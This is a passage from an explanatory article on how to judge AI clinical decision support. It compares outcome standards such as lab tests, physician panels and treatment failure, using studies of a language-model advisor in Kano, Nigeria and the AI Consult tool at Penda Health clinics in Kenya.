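| Standardized patients | What a clinician does when researchers know the right answer | Nobody is ill, so nobody can get better or worse |

A standard higher in the table measures something that matters more to patients, but often with less certainty. A troponin test can show within hours whether the woman with the aching jaw has damaged heart muscle. If she dies a month later, it may be because she was advised to see a dentist, because an ambulance came late, or because she stopped taking her tablets.

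Pathology results, which come from examining tissue, and hospital discharge diagnoses exist only for people who received that care. Suppose 1,000 people with jaw pain consult a chatbot and 20 of them have heart disease. The chatbot sends 12 of them to hospital, where doctors confirm the diagnosis, and tells the other eight to rest. A study that looks only at hospital diagnoses will find that the chatbot recognized 12 of 12 cases, when the true figure is 12 of 20. To find the other eight, researchers would have to investigate people whom the chatbot had reassured.

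A discharge diagnosis can also be wrong. Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019) point out in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* that doctors in standardized-patient studies typically gave the correct diagnosis less than half the time. Most of those studies took place in poorer countries and in primary care, and doctors in a large hospital probably do better. Still, researchers who report agreement with "the confirmed diagnosis" should say who confirmed it and with what evidence.

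Standardized patients avoid this problem because the researchers choose which illness each actor portrays. But actors can't fake a broken leg or a pregnancy, and so far researchers have validated the method only for single visits. Kwan and colleagues add that actors describe their symptoms clearly, while many real patients give a confused account.

Laboratory tests also have errors, and these matter most for rare conditions. If 2% of patients have an infection and a test wrongly flags 3% of the others, then about 60% of the positive results are false.

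### Three standards for the same care plans in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) applied several of these standards to the same care plans in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* Their study ran from January to May 2025 at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each of 660 patients first saw a community health worker with a three-year diploma, who drafted a plan for tests and treatment. A language model commented on the draft, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment.

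Nobody acted on the health workers' plans. This protected the patients and gave the researchers two versions of a plan for each patient, but it also prevented them from observing how either version would have affected the patient's health.

The treating physician later graded both versions without being told which was which. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not the physician had ordered them. Academic physicians from Kano also read the notes on 59 of the patients and graded both versions blind, with two from a pool of three reviewing each patient.

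The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. In 95% of encounters, they said the model helped them give better care.

The on-site physicians saw little improvement. Because of a software error, they had seen the unassisted plan first for every patient until late February, so the researchers used only later ratings, which covered about 450 patients. The physicians found something wrong with 64% of the unassisted plans. With the model's advice, this share was 0.9 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medication fell by 2.5 points from 38%. Tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients. In about half the cases, they judged the two versions equally harmful.

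The blinding was imperfect. When physicians guessed which version the model had influenced, they were right 58% of the time, and they tended to prefer the one they believed was assisted. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

The laboratory results show how often each version of the plan included a test for patients who turned out to have the condition, and for patients who didn't have it or had no symptoms of it.

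| Condition | Patients with it: tests before and after AI advice | Patients without it: tests before and after AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 13, then 12, of 15 | 300, then 278, of 560 |
| Urinary tract infection | 2, then 3, of 15 | 25, then 38, of 339 |
| Anemia | 4, then 5, of 49 | 37, then 60, of 400 |

Patients had one of these three conditions in 79 instances. The original plans included the right test in 19 of them and the revised plans in 20. The model's advice led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. The share of wrong treatment decisions for the three conditions was 7.4% before the advice and didn't change significantly after it.

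Grading a model's answer doesn't show a panel how a health worker will act on it. In one case, the model advised the health worker to make sure the patient's malaria test was positive before treating. The health worker instead deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug.

The tests also cast some doubt on using the on-site physicians as a standard. Before seeing the extra results, the physicians had ordered a blood test for only 4 of the 49 patients with anemia and a urine test for only 3 of the 15 with an infection. They learned the results before grading the health workers' plans, so their grades took this evidence into account, but they had no such results to correct their judgment of other illnesses.

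### Why the academic physicians disagreed

The academic physicians were much more positive about the model than the on-site physicians were. The table compares the two groups' ratings for the same 59 patients.

| Share of plans | Academic physicians: before AI advice | Change | On-site physicians: before AI advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63% | −16 points | 93% | −4 points |
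| Risk of short-term harm | 50% | −13 points | 91% | −5 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20% | −8 points | 47% | −7 points |

All three changes in the academics' ratings were statistically significant, and none of the changes in the on-site physicians' ratings were. This contrast somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the two groups' estimates for long-term harm were almost the same. The groups disagreed most clearly about which version would do less harm, and that gap is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The academics chose the assisted version about 25 percentage points more often than the unassisted one, while the on-site physicians slightly favored the unassisted one.

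Individual ratings also diverged. Kappa between the on-site physician and an academic was below 0.06 for short-term harm and about 0.3 for long-term harm.

Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 patients because the on-site physician had rated their unassisted plan as very harmful, or because their two versions had received very different ratings. The results therefore can't show how the academics would have judged all 660 patients. If anything, choosing patients with badly rated unassisted plans should have made the model look helpful in the on-site physicians' ratings, since an unusually harsh rating of one version tends to make the other look better.

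High blood pressure seems to explain much of the split. The model's feedback often included advice to deal with it, and the academics gave more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. The researchers had instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient had signs of a severe heart condition. Yet the study's example of the feedback includes advice to immediately recheck a reading of 163/107 in a patient who had come about a painful leg.

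Abaluck and colleagues offer two explanations. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians, who had met the patients, may have doubted that the patients would keep taking the tablets. This can't be resolved with a laboratory test, and it would take years of follow-up to learn whether the patients with treated blood pressure had fewer strokes.

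The on-site physicians' ratings and the laboratory tests agree on most other points. Both suggest that the advice led to more useless tests for some conditions and did little for diagnosis. The on-site physicians and the academics also agreed that the original plans had many faults, so the lack of improvement wasn't because the plans were already good.

The model made 3.8 recommendations per patient. By GPT-5's count, 53% of them would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the on-site physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that would have brought their plans closer to the physician's. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its advice on laboratory tests improved, but most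 of the gap remained. A reviewer who reads only the health worker's notes has the same incomplete picture as the model and may therefore find its advice sensible.

### Fewer errors in the notes at Penda Health

Two studies at Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi, came closer to measuring patient outcomes. Clinical officers with three years of training provide most of the care there. AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o, checks their notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge but can then ignore.

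*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which Penda had randomly assigned to half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits on five-point scales, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as an error.

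| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult |
|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% |

Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with kappas from 0.22 to 0.29. Their disagreement adds noise to the comparison but wouldn't by itself favor the clinicians who had the tool.

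More seriously, the panel saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool typically wrote about 600 characters per visit, and the others wrote 490. A clinician who asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer would seem to have made an error. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where this effect is probably strongest. But the panel also found fewer inappropriate medications in the group with the tool, and longer notes don't easily explain that.

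GPT-4.1 also rated the notes, and its ratings showed a 22% drop in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that the clinicians had in effect been writing for a language model, since AI Consult had been checking their notes. OpenAI makes both models and funded the study, and several of its employees were among the researchers.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients didn't respond, and the true rates could be quite different if people who were still ill were more or less likely to answer.

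Counting patients' later visits to other clinics as a sign of bad care can also be misleading, because it can make inappropriate prescriptions look beneficial. Only 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medication went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients were probably satisfied because they got the antibiotic they wanted.

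A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after seeing a clinician who didn't have access to AI Consult. The software was running in the background and had produced several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. The patient might have lived if someone had read and followed them, but a single case can't establish that.

### The trial of treatment failure

The second study was a randomized trial designed to measure patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report results for 9,691 patients who visited 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visits.

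The trial again found better notes with the AI tool. A panel of six family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the tool raised the odds of a better rating about 1.7 times each for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group.

In those raw figures, treatment failures were slightly less common without the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, meaning the odds of failure were lower with it. The adjustment accounts for which clinic and clinician the patients saw, and the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, treated 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure whoever treated them, the raw figures would make the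 tool look worse than it was. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.55 to 1.08, so the results are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a slight increase in failures.

Treatment failure also depended partly on expert judgment. It included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Two of the six family physicians independently decided whether each reported event counted as a treatment failure and whether it was related to the original visit, and a third settled disagreements they couldn't resolve by discussion. The physicians worked from summaries that didn't show whether the clinician had used the tool.

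The count of treatment failures is still a more objective standard than a rating of the notes, because something first had to happen to the patient. But unlike death, it depends partly on expert opinion. If the panel members shared a mistaken belief about which prescriptions are inappropriate, that belief could have affected both their ratings of the treatment plans and the count of treatment failures.

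Hospital admissions and deaths take much less judgment to assess. In the AI group, 14 patients were admitted or died, compared with 17 in the other group, and these numbers are far too small to compare. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations showing that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.

The trial lost only 90 of its 9,691 patients to follow-up, 61 in the AI group and 29 in the other, but these losses are not small compared with the 102 and 94 failures recorded in the two groups. If a third of the missing patients had done badly, the AI group would have had about 20 more failures and the other group about 10 more.

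### A trial too small, or a panel that rewards the wrong things

The Penda results could mean that panels reward things that don't help patients, such as fuller notes, or that the tool did help patients but the trial was too small to show it.

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which would have been a remarkable effect for software whose advice clinicians can ignore. The table shows how many patients a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting smaller effects. The last column adjusts for the similarity between patients of the same clinician, using the trial's assumed design effect of 1.5.

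| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group, before clustering | Patients per group, with clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.6% | 17,300 | 26,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.75% | 46,000 | 69,000 |

The trial had about 4,700 patients per group. Detecting even a one-fifth reduction in treatment failures, to 1.6% of patients, would have required more than five times as many.

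The last row is the most relevant to the panel's verdict. In the 2025 study, the panel found 13% fewer treatment errors. Even if the panel was entirely right and such errors caused every treatment failure, a 13% fall in failures would lower the rate only from 2.0% to about 1.75%. The trial would most likely have missed a benefit that small, so its result is very weak evidence against the panel's verdict.

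The two studies together suggest that most of the errors the panel counted had no serious consequences within two weeks. The figures from 2025 imply that the panel found a treatment error in about 57% of visits to clinicians without the tool, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Many minor illnesses get better despite the wrong drug, and some errors, such as ignoring high blood pressure, take years to cause harm, so a 13% reduction in errors doesn't mean that 13% of patients are better off.

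The trial's more specific measures also somewhat support the view that panels overrate the benefit. The panel thought the treatment plans had improved, but there was no improvement in the correct use of antibiotics for patients with a fever or in the detection and treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients. One result favored the tool, with antibiotic spending about 15 cents lower per patient.

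The family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. Advice can't reduce treatment failures if clinicians don't follow it, so the panel's verdicts could be accurate even if the tool had only a weak effect on patients. Clinicians may also have passed on some of the benefit to the group without the tool by talking with colleagues at the same clinic.

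The trial's small size is enough to explain why it found no significant effect on treatment failure. The best evidence that reviewers can approve of changes that do little for patients comes from Nigeria, where the academic physicians approved of the revised plans although laboratory tests showed almost no improvement in detecting the three conditions. The academics may still have been right about blood pressure, which the tests didn't cover.

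A trial of one condition could use an objective measure without needing 100,000 patients. If a tool mainly helps clinicians notice high blood pressure, researchers could enroll patients who have it and measure their blood pressure again six months later. Nearly every patient would contribute useful information, whereas about 98% of patients in the Penda trial had no treatment failure. But Agweyu and colleagues point out that a measure for one disease can't capture the value of a tool that advises on all of them.
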